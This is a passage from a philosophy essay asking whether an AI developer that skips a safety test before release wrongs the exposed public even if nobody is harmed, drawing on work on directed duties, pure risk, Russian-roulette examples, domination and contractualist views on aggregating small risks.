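# Whether developers can act irresponsibly toward the public without wronging any particular person

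## Wronging a person, doing wrong and acting irresponsibly

In moral philosophy, to wrong someone is to fail to do what one owed that person, which gives them a complaint of their own. Doing wrong is broader. Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong and also wrongs the friend, but wantonly wrecking a remote coral reef may be wrong even though nobody in particular has a grievance. Philosophers disagree about whether any wrongdoing leaves nobody with a grievance and, if so, how much does. The disagreement matters for companies that release risky technology to the public, because a careless company may be lucky and injure no one. Anyone judging its conduct must then work out whether there is still a fault and what sort of fault it is.

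Suppose, in a case we can call the skipped test, that a developer plans a $5 million safety test for a new AI model but skips it and releases the model. Given the evidence available at the time, the release exposes each of 100 million people to a one in ten million chance of death. No one dies. The chance is evidence-relative, meaning that it depends on the evidence at the time of the decision, so the outcome does not change it. Philosophers call a risk that someone imposes but that never turns into harm a pure risk. The case as described does not specify why the developer skipped the test or whether anyone there had worked out the odds.

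### Harm without wronging, and wronging without harm

The developer may have wronged someone even though it hurt nobody. Ordinary cases do not support the assumption that wronging a person requires harming them.

On the usual account, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, or worse off than they were before. *In defense of no one* (Bowen and Goodrich, 2025) mentions both versions and a rival account, on which an act can harm someone by putting them in a state that is bad in itself, even if their life is good on the whole. The skipped test harms nobody on any of these accounts, unless exposure to a risk is itself a harm, as some philosophers hold.

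People often harm others without wronging them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from the losers' wasted effort and disappointment, but that society grants the losers no legal or moral right against this kind of suffering. It intervenes only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. A developer who ruins a rival by making a better product harms the rival in the same way. Bowen and Goodrich give self-defence as another example, since a person who permissibly injures a culpable attacker does not wrong the attacker.

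The converse case, in which someone is wronged but not harmed, matters more here. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, takes an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, Ripstein lets himself into your home with burglary keys that don't damage the locks and naps in your bed. He wears a hairnet and lint-free pajamas and leaves everything clean. You are no worse off and may never find out, but almost everyone agrees that he has wronged you.

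A real trespass comes close to this. In February 1994 a Wisconsin firm had to deliver a mobile home, and the only road was under as much as seven feet of snow. The firm asked Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired farming couple, for permission to cross their field. They refused repeatedly, and its employees ploughed a path across the field anyway. A jury awarded the couple $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. A lower court struck out the larger sum, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin restored it in *Harvey F. Jacque and Lois C. Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc* (1997). The court held, however, that the loss of the right to keep others out is itself an actual harm, even when nobody can put a price on it. One can use the word that way, but then every invasion of a right is a harm by definition, and calling something a harm no longer helps to decide whether someone had a right in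 the first place. Ripstein's nap therefore separates harming someone from violating their rights more clearly than this case does.

How can an act wrong you if it makes your life go no worse? Many people assume that an act wrongs a person because it goes against some interest of theirs, a view the philosopher David Owens calls the injury hypothesis. Owens rejects it and explains such wrongs by a special interest. He holds that you have an interest in it being true that others wrong you if they use your things without your consent. Healey finds this explanation empty, since one might as well say that a man wrongs a stranger on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because the stranger has an interest in his not singing.

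Healey prefers to use people's interests to justify the principles that govern conduct. He draws on contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Your interests in privacy and autonomy give you good reason to reject a principle that lets others use your bed when they like. You are therefore entitled to expect people to keep out, and anyone who comes in wrongs you, whether or not that particular visit sets back any of your interests.

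This explanation applies to risk more easily than the nap example does. Ripstein at least used your bed, while the developer who skipped the test touched no one's body or property. If wronging someone means breaking a principle that people may insist on, the lack of contact need not matter. But whether people may insist on a principle against risks as small as one in ten million is still an open question, and the nap example doesn't help answer it.

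### What marks a duty to someone

The philosopher Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), distinguishes two kinds of moral judgement. Judgements such as "X did wrong in doing A" concern an agent and an act. Judgements such as "X wronged Y by doing A", "X has a duty to Y to do A" and "Y has a right against X" relate two agents, and Thompson calls them bipolar, by analogy with the two poles of an electrical apparatus. The duty in such a judgement is a directed duty, meaning that it is owed to a particular person. Breaching an undirected duty is also wrong, but that duty is owed to no particular person.

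A duty can involve a second person without being directed, that is, owed to that person. Suppose a man pries unjustly into his neighbour's affairs, and the neighbour lies to put him off. Thompson has the liar say, "You are the occasion, not the victim, of my fall." Thompson thinks the neighbour may well have reason to be ashamed, because there is more to honesty than justice, but has not wronged the man who pried.

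Thompson's remarks on promising show how easily wronging someone is confused with simply doing wrong. John Rawls had explained the duty to keep a promise as a duty to do one's part in a fair and useful practice. A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon objected that this puts everyone who takes part in the practice in the same position as the person who received the promise. Recycling does work that way, since someone who never recycles fails to do his part in a common effort but lets down no neighbour in particular. A promise, however, is owed to a particular person. If developers have a settled custom of testing models before release, one should ask whether it is more like recycling or promising before saying that a breach wrongs the public.

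What the other party may do about a duty helps show whether the duty is directed. Stephen Darwall's *Bipolar Obligation* (2013) starts with the promisee, who can release the promiser or insist on performance and, if the promise is broken, can expect an apology and decide whether to forgive. Third parties can do none of this in their own right. They may be indignant at a broken promise, but only the promisee is in a position to resent it. An apology must also be addressed to someone, so a victim who finds a sincere admission of guilt in the culprit's private diary has not, Darwall remarks, found an apology.

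Consent in this sense differs from not minding. Darwall adapts an imaginary society from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which people think it wrong to step on someone's foot unless that person doesn't mind. Nobody there has the authority to give or refuse permission; whether a person minds is only one of the facts that make an act right or wrong. A developer that surveys the public, finds a high tolerance for risk and skips the test has likewise learned about people's preferences without asking any of them for permission.

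Darwall holds that everyone, simply as a member of the moral community, has standing to demand compliance with undirected duties and to blame those who fall short. He compares directed and undirected duties to civil and criminal law. The injured party decides whether to sue, and generally nobody else can sue on her behalf, whereas the public's representatives decide whether to prosecute a crime, whatever the victim prefers. Other things being equal, someone who breaks a directed duty also does wrong in the undirected sense, but doing wrong in the undirected sense does not entail breaking a directed duty. Darwall tentatively suggests that the duties not to destroy beauty wantonly and not to foul the environment might be owed to nobody, though his argument does not depend on there being any such duties.

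If the developer owed the skipped test to each of the 100 million people, each of them could have demanded it and may resent its absence even now. Waiver is harder to apply. A user can accept her own small chance of death, but the developer cannot run the test for some people and not others, so her consent does not free it from the duty while anyone else refuses. This is odd but not fatal, since a promise made to two people at once works the same way: either can give up her claim, and the promiser must still perform for the other. Repair is also hard to apply, because there is no loss to make good. *Neglecting others and making it up to them* offers one way round this difficulty. It locates wronging in the failure to treat other people's moral status as a firm constraint on what one does, and it treats amends as mainly a way to counterbalance that neglect, with paying for damage secondary.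 On such an account, the developer could owe the exposed people something, perhaps a frank admission and a changed practice, even though they lost nothing.

Whether a duty is owed to particular people also affects how the developer can defend itself. Thompson imagines killing a woman named Sylvia for her organs to save five patients, and notes that she is still wronged despite the good purpose. Common sense agrees, even if killing her would prevent several murders. Imposing a risk of one in ten million is very different from killing someone, so the verdict about Sylvia should not be applied directly. Still, if the developer did owe each exposed person the test, it cannot justify itself to them merely by adding up the benefits other people got from an earlier release. If the duty was owed to no one in particular, or there was no duty, a comparison of harms and benefits could count for more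 in the developer's defence.

### Whether every moral duty has a claimant

In *The Moral Nexus*, R. Jay Wallace (2019) defends the boldest position on this question. He argues that morality between persons consists of requirements that each of us owes to others, and that somebody holds a claim corresponding to each requirement. He models these requirements on promises, but they can hold between people who have made no promise and never met. In an interview in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he says that we owe it to strangers on the pavement not to block their way, and that we plausibly owe it to future people not to leave them a planet hostile to human life. His account clearly covers what a developer owes to users of its AI model whom it will never meet. It also applies to developers that are companies, since Wallace thinks sufficiently complex organisations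 can wrong others and be wronged.

This leaves little room for wrongdoing that wrongs no one. Wallace does allow that a person who disregards the beauty of the natural world shows a moral defect, in a broad sense of "moral", even though no one has a claim to complain of it. The skipped test cannot go in that category, because people's lives are at stake. So anyone who follows Wallace must hold either that the developer wronged the people it exposed or that, as far as what we owe each other is concerned, it did nothing wrong. *Does it matter whether we do wrong?* goes further and argues that moral thought would do better to discard the idea of doing wrong and attend only to wronging.

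In a review of *The Moral Nexus*, Rahul Kumar (2020) explains that Wallace locates the wrong in the agent's failure to treat a person's claim as a constraint when deliberating, rather than in what happens to that person. On this view, a developer that never considered the people exposed to its model could have wronged them all before anyone used it, even if no one was harmed, provided they had a claim to begin with.

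There are several arguments against Wallace's general thesis. Thompson reports Joseph Raz's view that a blanket denial of victimless wrongdoing would be a strong and implausible claim, and the shameful lie to the man who pried is a small example of why. Kumar's counterexample is the duty of affluent people to help relieve poverty. They may choose whom to help and how, so no particular poor person can say that a given donor owed her help, yet giving nothing is wrong. Wallace replies that each person in need has a claim that each affluent person contribute a fair share to the common effort. Kumar finds it implausible that the stingy donor wrongs all of them. He thinks that those in need can still hold the donor to account, because the donor has acted in a way that no one could justify to them. If that is right, accountability does not require a claimant whom the agent has wronged, and Wallace's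 thesis loses much of its support.

Bowen and Goodrich imagine a policymaker, Alma, who can deplete resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next century and much worse a few centuries on, though still worth living. Her choice also affects which people will exist later. No one who lives in the depleted world can say that conservation would have left them better off, since they would never have been born. Bowen and Goodrich conclude that Alma would act impermissibly by depleting resources but would wrong nobody. The example makes it hard to deny that some wrongs have no victim, but it doesn't show that skipping the test is one of them, because the people whom the developer exposed to risk exist whether or not it runs the test.

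The disagreement between Wallace and Darwall matters in practice for outsiders who judge a company. Lewis (2019), in *The moral nexus, by R. Jay Wallace*, notes that for Wallace a third party who blames must take up the standpoint of the person whose resentment is warranted. If no one has been wronged, there is no such standpoint. Darwall gives outsiders their own standing as members of the moral community, so on his view an auditor can hold the developer to account without first identifying someone who was wronged.

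### Negligence, recklessness and "merely irresponsible" conduct

Conduct is irresponsible, as the term is used here, when someone takes or ignores a risk to others without the care the situation calls for, whether or not harm results. Two familiar forms are negligence and recklessness. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, as when a driver reverses without looking. Recklessness is noticing the risk and going ahead without adequate reason, as when a driver sees children by the road and keeps up his speed because he is late. (Lawyers often use "negligence" more broadly, for any failure to take reasonable care.) Recklessness is usually the more serious fault, because the reckless person knowingly puts others at risk.

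Skipping the test could be reckless or negligent, depending on facts the case leaves out. If the developer's managers knew the odds and dropped the test to save the $5 million, they were reckless, unless they had some better reason than the money. If they dropped it because nobody had asked what the test was for, they were negligent. Organisations are harder to judge than drivers because knowledge can be divided among several people. An engineer may have put the odds in a memo that the executive who cancelled the test never opened. Each of them may seem to have done little or nothing wrong individually, even though the company had the information and acted as if it did not.

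Both words describe an agent's relation to a risk, but they don't specify whom, if anyone, the agent wronged. Showing that a particular person has a complaint takes a further step, and the New York court's 1928 decision in *Palsgraf* depended on that step. People who call a company "merely irresponsible" often want to avoid claiming that it wronged anyone in particular, but the phrase has two readings that should be distinguished.

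Calling a company irresponsible may mean that it did wrong although it wronged no one. In that case it broke an undirected duty, and on Darwall's account anybody may blame it and demand that it do better. The charge may instead mean that the company showed a fault of character or procedure that falls short of wrong. Darwall insists that not every moral failing is a wrong, since an act is wrong only if it would be blameworthy when done without excuse. He quotes Mill on things that we "perhaps dislike or despise" people for not doing, while admitting that they were not bound to do them. We can think less of people in this way without demanding anything of them. Lewis gives a related example of a friend who turns down your invitation to a walking holiday because he would rather go with newer friends. You may reasonably feel let down, and he might do well to make it up to you, but he has done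 nothing for which you could forgive him.

What a critic may ask for depends on which reading is correct. A company with a fault short of wrong can expect customers to trust it less and good engineers to work elsewhere, but it has not failed to do anything that others could require of it. That seems to describe a developer that keeps untidy records and decides things late, as long as those habits endanger nobody. It is hard to believe of a developer that knowingly exposes 100 million people to a chance of death to save $5 million, since most of us would blame the people responsible and think our blame justified. Darwall's criterion cannot prove that this second developer acted wrongly, though, because it ties wrongness so closely to blameworthiness that anyone who doubts one will doubt the other. Proving it requires a separate argument.

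Someone judging the skipped test must therefore answer four questions. Did the developer wrong each person it exposed to the risk, even though it harmed none of them? If a single person would have no complaint about a one-in-ten-million risk, does it matter that 100 million people bore it? If no individual has a complaint, did the developer break a duty it owed to the public but to no particular person? And did it assess the risk and decide about it carelessly, given what it knew or should have known on the day of release?

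## Whether a risk that never causes harm wrongs the person exposed

Philosophers who ask whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms usually start from a much simpler case than the skipped test. In Bowen's version, from *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (2022), a woman is asleep when her housemate points a revolver at her and pulls the trigger in a game of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and the housemate never plays again. If the revolver had six chambers and one bullet, the woman had a one-in-six chance of being shot.

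If the housemate had confessed in the morning, the sleeper might have become frightened, bought a lock or moved out. Those harms would come from learning about the game, so suppose she never finds out. That leaves a pure risk, a term from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" (1986).

Nearly everyone agrees that the housemate did wrong, but it takes a little more to show that she wronged the sleeper in particular. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points to several signs that the game infringed one of the sleeper's rights. No amount of pleasure, for the housemate or anyone else, could justify it. The sleeper or a bystander could have used force to stop it, even extreme force, and the state could fairly punish the housemate afterwards. Punishment is the weakest sign, because the state also punishes conduct that wrongs nobody in particular.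 The sleeper's permission to defend herself is better evidence, since it suggests that the housemate was breaking a duty owed to the sleeper.

Whether the verdict also applies to a developer depends on the reason for it. If the sleeper has a complaint because the risk was large, for instance, someone whom a developer exposes to a one-in-ten-million chance of harm may not have one.

### Whether the risk itself harms the sleeper

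If exposure to a risk were itself a harm, courts and moral philosophers could directly apply their existing rules about when harm calls for compensation and when people may use force to prevent it.

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that exposure to risk is itself a harm because it thwarts a preference. In her example, a man flies passengers in a plane whose engine he has neglected to repair, and they land safely. The passengers would rather have been among travellers whose planes crash less often. On her view, he left them worse off by putting them in a riskier group, and landing safely does not cancel that loss. The sleeper would likewise have preferred not to be at risk. She never found out, but on this theory a thwarted preference can make a person's life go worse without her noticing.

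Bowen's objection depends on why people mind being at risk. Suppose Dan wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes, so getting his wish has done him no good. Most of us likewise want to avoid risk in order to avoid injury, so if no injury follows, not getting that wish does not by itself make us worse off. Bowen allows that some people may dislike risk for its own sake. But the housemate's game would be no more acceptable if the sleeper did not dislike risk for its own sake, or if she were a newborn baby with no preferences about risk.

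Adriana Placani argues that the harm is to the sleeper's dignity. Someone who deliberately exposes another person to danger without her consent treats her as if her moral worth did not count, and everyone has an interest in not being treated that way. This describes well what the sleeper might resent if she knew about the game. But Bowen thinks the game is disrespectful because the housemate already had a duty to the sleeper not to play it, so the disrespect can't be the source of the duty.

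Bowen also uses arithmetic to argue against every view that treats risk as a harm. Suppose that an electric shock reduces a person's wellbeing by 100 units, and that being at risk of a shock reduces it by 100 units multiplied by the probability of the shock. One victim faces a probability of 0.5 and another 0.25, and both are shocked. Adding the harm of the risk to the harm of the shock gives a total of 150 units for the first victim and 125 for the second. Yet it seems clear that the two have suffered equally.

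Finkelstein's answer to this sort of problem is that the harm of the risk is absorbed into the injury when the injury comes. Both victims then end up 100 units worse off. But the first had already lost 50 units before the shock and the second only 25, so the same shock must have harmed the first by another 50 units and the second by another 75. Bowen finds that no more believable than the original result. The figures are illustrative, but the difficulty arises for anyone who thinks a bigger risk is a bigger harm.

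### Whether the sleeper loses safe options

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, compares imposing a risk to laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps on the trap, walking there is no longer an acceptable choice. Following Joseph Raz, he holds that people lead autonomous lives only if they have an adequate range of acceptable options, and he concludes that a risk can reduce a person's autonomy without physically injuring her. Oberdiek counts this as a non-material harm, although one could agree that the risk reduces her autonomy without calling that a harm.

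The account works well for people who are awake and making plans. A family living beside a road full of reckless drivers has lost something if the children can't safely play outside, even in a year without accidents. The account fits the sleeper much less well. Bowen asks which valuable option the housemate took from the sleeper, and it is hard to name one. The housemate risked destroying her autonomy, since a bullet would have ended all her future choices, but no bullet was fired and she woke with the same choices as before.

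Babies and people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease can't lose autonomy in this way either, and playing roulette with them is no better. Another problem is that, on Oberdiek's view, the possibility of injury closes off an option however unlikely the injury is. A trap that springs half the time would then restrict a walker no more than one that springs once in 200 times, although laying the first is surely worse. Autonomy may explain why some risks wrong the people who have to live with them, but it doesn't explain the roulette case, which everyone finds clearest.

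### The case against counting risk as a harm

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a harm here. Richard Arneson says that a risk of suffering harm is not itself a harm. Stephen Perry also doubts that exposing someone to a possible injury counts as injuring her. He objects that Finkelstein's account makes the harm depend on taste, because people can prefer almost anything, including danger. Oberdiek argues against avoiding this problem by counting only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, because the risk then disappears. A fully informed sleeper would know that the hammer was going to fall on an empty chamber and would have nothing to object to.

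Bowen doesn't think this dilemma defeats Finkelstein. Anyone who measures wellbeing by preferences already accepts that it varies with taste, and a person can be well informed about the odds before a decision without knowing the outcome. Rowe attacks Finkelstein's view more thoroughly in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, which considers risks that depend on someone's evidence separately from risks that exist whatever anyone believes.

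In Rowe's first case, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and doesn't notice. She means to kill him and reasonably believes she has loaded one live round, but the round is a blank. Given Beth's evidence, Adam has a one-in-six chance of dying when she pulls the trigger, yet he would be unhurt even if the gun went off. Rowe argues that such a risk exists only in Beth's mind and so can't set back any of Adam's interests. Oberdiek's defenders might say that an interest in having options isn't physical and can be set back without anything physical touching it. Rowe answers that a trap changes the path it is on, whereas Beth's degree of confidence changes nothing about the bench.

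Rowe argues that the risk does not harm Adam even if it is a real feature of the world. In his example, Beth connects a gun to a bingo machine with twenty balls, so that it shoots Adam if number 13 comes up. Any harm from the risk itself would have to occur while the balls are tumbling, because Adam is not yet at risk before Beth switches the machine on, and the matter is settled once a ball is drawn. Suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, foresees that number 13 will not come up. A guardian looking after Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine, although she ought to pay something if the risk itself were harming him. Someone may object that real guardians have no such forecast, but then the risk matters because of their ignorance, and Rowe has already argued that a risk of that kind harms nobody.

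The guardian's attitude is an imperfect test of harm. Before hearing the forecast, she would have paid a good deal to stop the machine, and a defender of risk as harm could say that this earlier attitude is the relevant one. I still think Rowe is right on the usual comparative meaning of harm, because Adam would have gone home in the same condition if he had spent the afternoon on a different bench.

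The risk from the skipped test is evidence-relative, so if Rowe is right, the release harmed none of the 100 million people by exposing them to that risk. That matters for compensation, which many people think requires a harm, although David McCarthy has argued that someone can owe compensation for a risk alone.

People exposed to a risk may have a complaint even if the risk itself is not a harm. Rowe thinks that Beth wrongs Adam whether her cartridge is live or blank, though he adds that imposing a risk is less wrong than it would be if the risk were itself a harm. Ripstein's nap example shows that people can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. The sceptics have ruled out one explanation of the sleeper's complaint, and the remaining explanations cannot rely on a hidden injury.

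### Explaining the wrong by the killing that might have happened

Most people would say the housemate shouldn't have pulled the trigger because she could have killed someone. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, build a theory on this answer. They start by observing that if an act is wrong, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. That seems true whatever makes the act wrong. If it is wrong to wreck a coral reef wantonly, it can be wrong to risk wrecking one, for reasons that need not involve the autonomy of swimmers. An account that gives risk a special harm of its own, or ties it to autonomy, leaves out this connection between the wrongness of an act and the wrongness of risking it.

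*What's Wrong with Risk?* also raises an objection from determinism. If earlier events fix everything that happens, then the hammer was always going to fall on an empty chamber, and it is hard to see how the game could have reduced the sleeper's welfare or options. Yet we wouldn't excuse the housemate if we learned that determinism is true.

Parr and Slavny call their alternative the Buck-Passing Account. On this view, when it is wrong to risk doing something, it is wrong because the risk-taker raises the probability of the facts that would make doing it wrong. By pulling the trigger, the housemate makes it more likely that she will end the sleeper's life and violate the sleeper's right not to be killed. The account passes the buck by relying on a separate theory of killing to determine which facts matter.

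The Buck-Passing Account is a version of Unificationism, which explains the wrong of risking an act by the wrong of the act itself. A rival version, the Simple Account, appeals to the general moral fact that killing is wrong, not to the probability of the features that make it wrong. The two differ in how well they can account for intentions. Suppose that killing is sometimes wrong partly because of the killer's intention, and that the housemate wants the sleeper dead. Pulling the trigger doesn't make it more likely that she has this intention, since she already has it. The Buck-Passing Account therefore has trouble explaining how her intention makes the gamble wrong, while the Simple Account does not.

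Thomson raised a doubt about the whole approach. If the gun doesn't fire, the sleeper isn't harmed, so harm to the sleeper can't explain why the housemate infringed a right. Defenders of the Simple Account reply that this doubt concerns particular facts, whereas the wrongness of killing is a general fact that holds whether or not the housemate kills anyone.

But because it is so general, it also holds when someone makes toast in a flat with neighbours upstairs. We still need to know how much risk is too much, and the Buck-Passing Account at least includes probability in the explanation. Both versions also leave a gap. Killing someone wrongs her, but it doesn't follow that raising the chance of wronging someone wrongs her too. Suppose a friend tosses a coin to decide whether to break a promise to you. Because of how it lands, he keeps the promise, and you never hear about the coin. He has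 acted shabbily, but it is debatable whether he has failed to give you anything he owed you. Unificationism explains well why the housemate acted wrongly, but to show that she wronged the sleeper, one has to add that the sleeper had a claim against the gamble itself.

### Being at someone's mercy

That claim may be a claim not to be in another person's power. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) try to explain what is wrong with taking someone's life in your hands, as the contractualist Rahul Kumar says a drunk driver does. They borrow the idea of domination from republican political theory, particularly the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Such power is objectionable because its holder can use it at will and with impunity, while the person under it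 has no control over how it is used.

The housemate had this kind of power for as long as the game lasted. She decided, for reasons of her own, whether the sleeper would face death, and the sleeper could not refuse or get away. Maheshwari and Nyholm are mainly interested in larger cases. In Chandler, Arizona, in 2018, residents threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". Companies had moved their trials to Arizona to avoid California's stricter rules, and no procedure required them to consult people along the route. On the domination account, these residents had a complaint even if no car ever hit them.

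I am troubled by how this account relates having power to using it. The kind master dominates without ever interfering. By the same reasoning, a housemate who keeps a loaded revolver in a drawer already dominates the sleeper every night. Yet something much worse happens on the night she pulls the trigger. Maheshwari and Nyholm can say that she then exercises her power, but what makes this so bad seems to be the chance of death, which takes us back to the other accounts. They also count negligence as one way of exercising dominating power, but someone who forgets to turn off the gas endangers the other people in the house without ruling over them in any ordinary sense.

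They don't claim that all risky conduct is dominating, and they mean their account to supplement the others. On that reading, it identifies a separate complaint, that someone else decided what danger you would face without giving you a say. The residents of Chandler could have made that complaint even if the cars had been safer than human drivers.

### A right against risk, and the problem of paralysis

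The most direct explanation is that the sleeper has a right that others not expose her to a risk of harm. McCarthy defends such a right. It gives others a duty owed to the sleeper herself, which Unificationism lacks.

Those who tie rights to a person's interests may ask how the housemate could violate a right without setting back any of the sleeper's interests. Bowen suggests that people have a right to safety as well as a right against actual injury. He borrows Timothy Williamson's comparison of a ball at the bottom of a hole with a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither ball falls, but the second easily could have, and the sleeper was like the second ball. On this proposal, a person has a right against an act if it would leave her sufficiently worse off in at least one situation close to the actual one. The sleeper would have died if the cylinder had been in a slightly different position,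 so the housemate violated her right.

Rowe's blank cartridge case is a problem for this view, which depends on whether there was a close situation in which Beth loaded a live round. If she picked from a mixed box, there was. If the factory had filled the whole box with blanks by mistake, perhaps there wasn't, and then Adam would have no such right against her, although her evidence and conduct were the same in both cases. Bowen also mentions the simpler view that people's rights depend on what the available evidence supports. This seems better to me for judging a developer, because an outsider can find out what the developer's engineers knew on the day of release but can hardly measure how close the world came to disaster.

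On either version, a right against risk could forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that our brakes may fail and cause an accident when we drive to work, and any electrical appliance may short-circuit and start a fire. In Smith's example, a man who uses his toaster creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills his neighbour. If every risk of harm infringes a right, and it is always wrong to infringe a right, then nobody may drive or make toast. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

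One remedy is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain threshold, but this has two problems. Smith raises the first with a safer version of the roulette game. If the threshold is one in 500,000, and the shooter chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the victim's chance of death is one in 600,000, so the shooter infringes no right. Yet he still couldn't justify the game by the fun of it, and a bystander could still use force to stop him. The second problem is that a threshold gives people a reason to spread risks around. In an example of McCarthy's, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, exposing his one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, exposing each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between the two figures, only dumping in the pond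 infringes anyone's right, although dumping in the river is far more likely to hurt somebody.

McCarthy therefore keeps the right against every risk but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from your stockpile when there is no time to ask you. He infringes your right, but his need outweighs it. Everyday risks would be permissible for the same reason. Smith objects that this makes rights very easy to outweigh, since a wish for toast is now enough. It also makes it difficult to explain why the 100,000 revolvers are so much worse than the toaster. McCarthy appeals to intention, because the player means to impose a risk and the cook doesn't. So Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he plays a round of the safer roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, not to endanger anybody,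 but if he accepts, he behaves hardly any better than the man who plays for the thrill.

A third reply appeals to the fair exchange of risks. As Maheshwari and Nyholm note, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, driving is possible only because people on the road accept small risks from one another and take precautions in return. I may endanger you slightly by driving to work because you may do the same to me, and both of us are better off than if nobody drove. This explains why driving is permissible without weakening rights, and why the permission doesn't extend to drunk drivers, who impose more than their share of risk. But the exchange must also benefit the people in it. Two housemates who secretly played Russian roulette on each other would expose each other equally, and neither would act permissibly. The reply also doesn't cover people who bear a risk but get little from the practice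 that creates it, such as a child who lives beside a motorway.

Smith's own solution is to redefine risk. If the neighbour died in a fire that began with a slice of toast, we would look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If someone died in a game of roulette, we would need no such explanation, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and might as well have been in that one. Smith says that roulette carries a high *normic* risk, meaning that death would be one of its normal outcomes even if it was very improbable. On this view, people have a right not to be exposed to high normic risk, which forbids every version of roulette but permits making toast.

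This separates the two cases better than the other replies do, but it relies heavily on what needs explaining. Smith suggests, only tentatively, that this matters because we hold people less responsible for harm that comes about through an independent mishap. He also leaves room for a second right against highly probable harm. That seems wise, since a very likely injury should give its victim a complaint even if it would take an unusual mechanism to cause it.

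Of these replies, fair exchange seems to me to explain driving best and Smith's to explain roulette best, and the two are compatible. We still need outweighing for emergencies, when one person must endanger another to prevent something worse. A bare threshold is the weakest reply, though it is the easiest to write into a rule.

### From one sleeper to the public

Exposing an identifiable person to serious danger for no good reason wrongs that person even if no injury follows, and whether or not the risk itself counts as a harm. Suppose a developer tries out an untested robot beside a cleaner without telling him, although its engineers know there is a one-in-six chance that the machine will crush him. Even if he finishes his shift unhurt, the developer has wronged him. He would have been entitled to demand that the developer stop the test, and it owes him the truth and an apology, though perhaps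 not damages. The fact that he escaped injury may affect how harshly we blame the engineers, which is a question of moral luck, but he still has a complaint against the developer.

The most obvious difference between the skipped test and the roulette is the size of the risk. But if the housemate picked at random from about 1.7 million revolvers with a single bullet among them, the sleeper would face the same one-in-ten-million chance of death as the release gave each member of the public, and the game would still seem to wrong her. The cases also differ in who benefits. The housemate endangers the sleeper only for amusement, and she gains nothing from the game, whereas a new AI model may be useful to many of the people it endangers, some of whom will have chosen to use it. However, the exchange of risks is much less equal than on the road, because members of the public don't expose the developer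 to anything comparable.

How a death would have come about also matters. If the test was meant to catch a known fault that could kill a user without any further mishap, the release resembles Russian roulette with a great many revolvers. If a death would have required a string of unrelated failures, the release is more like an everyday risk such as making toast. The case as described is compatible with either.

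Finally, the housemate put one particular person at risk, while the developer had nobody particular in mind, and no one could have said beforehand which of the 100 million would die if anyone did. The sleeper's complaint rests entirely on what the game might have done to her. Each member of the public can complain only of a tiny chance of being killed, and it is not yet clear whether a judge should weigh these complaints one at a time or together.

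## Small risks spread over very many people

A one-in-ten-million chance of death is about the risk of one car trip, according to American figures cited in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024). Hardly anyone would resent the risk of one extra trip. But the skipped test exposed 100 million people to that risk, which would cause ten deaths on average, and most of us would condemn a company that knowingly let ten people die to save $5 million. Our verdict on the developer seems to depend on whether we consider each person's risk separately or add the risks together.

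Philosophers who consider each person's objection to a risk separately usually use T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). They have disagreed for about twenty years over how to apply it to risk.

### Complaints before and after the outcome

Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that allow an act. Endörfer explains that two rules limit what counts as a reasonable rejection. Under the individualist restriction, an objection must rest on what a principle would do to a single person, so people cannot combine their objections. Under the greater burden principle, you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. In practice, one finds the strongest objection that any one person has to each option and chooses the option whose strongest objection is weakest.

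Scanlon's best-known example shows why people find this attractive. Steuwer (2021) retells it in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to rescue him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. If we could add up the viewers' annoyance, with enough viewers it would outweigh Jones's pain. But no single viewer would suffer anything comparable to that pain, so on Scanlon's test we must rescue Jones however many people are watching.

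Jones is certain to suffer, but when harm is only possible, contractualists must also decide whether to discount a complaint for the chance that the harm will not happen. On the ex ante version, a person's complaint is the objection she has before the outcome is known, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death gives her a thousandth of the complaint she would have against certain death. Johann Frick defends this version in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), as do Aaron James in "Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope" (2012) and Rahul Kumar in "Risking and Wronging" (2015). On the ex post version, which Scanlon adopted in his book, whoever turns out to be harmed has a full objection, however unlikely it was that the harm would fall on that person.

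Endörfer points out that ex post contractualists, despite their name, consider the outcome one should expect at the time of the decision, not the actual outcome. So on either version of contractualism, a developer can't defend a careless release by saying that it happened to hurt nobody.

### Frick's vaccines

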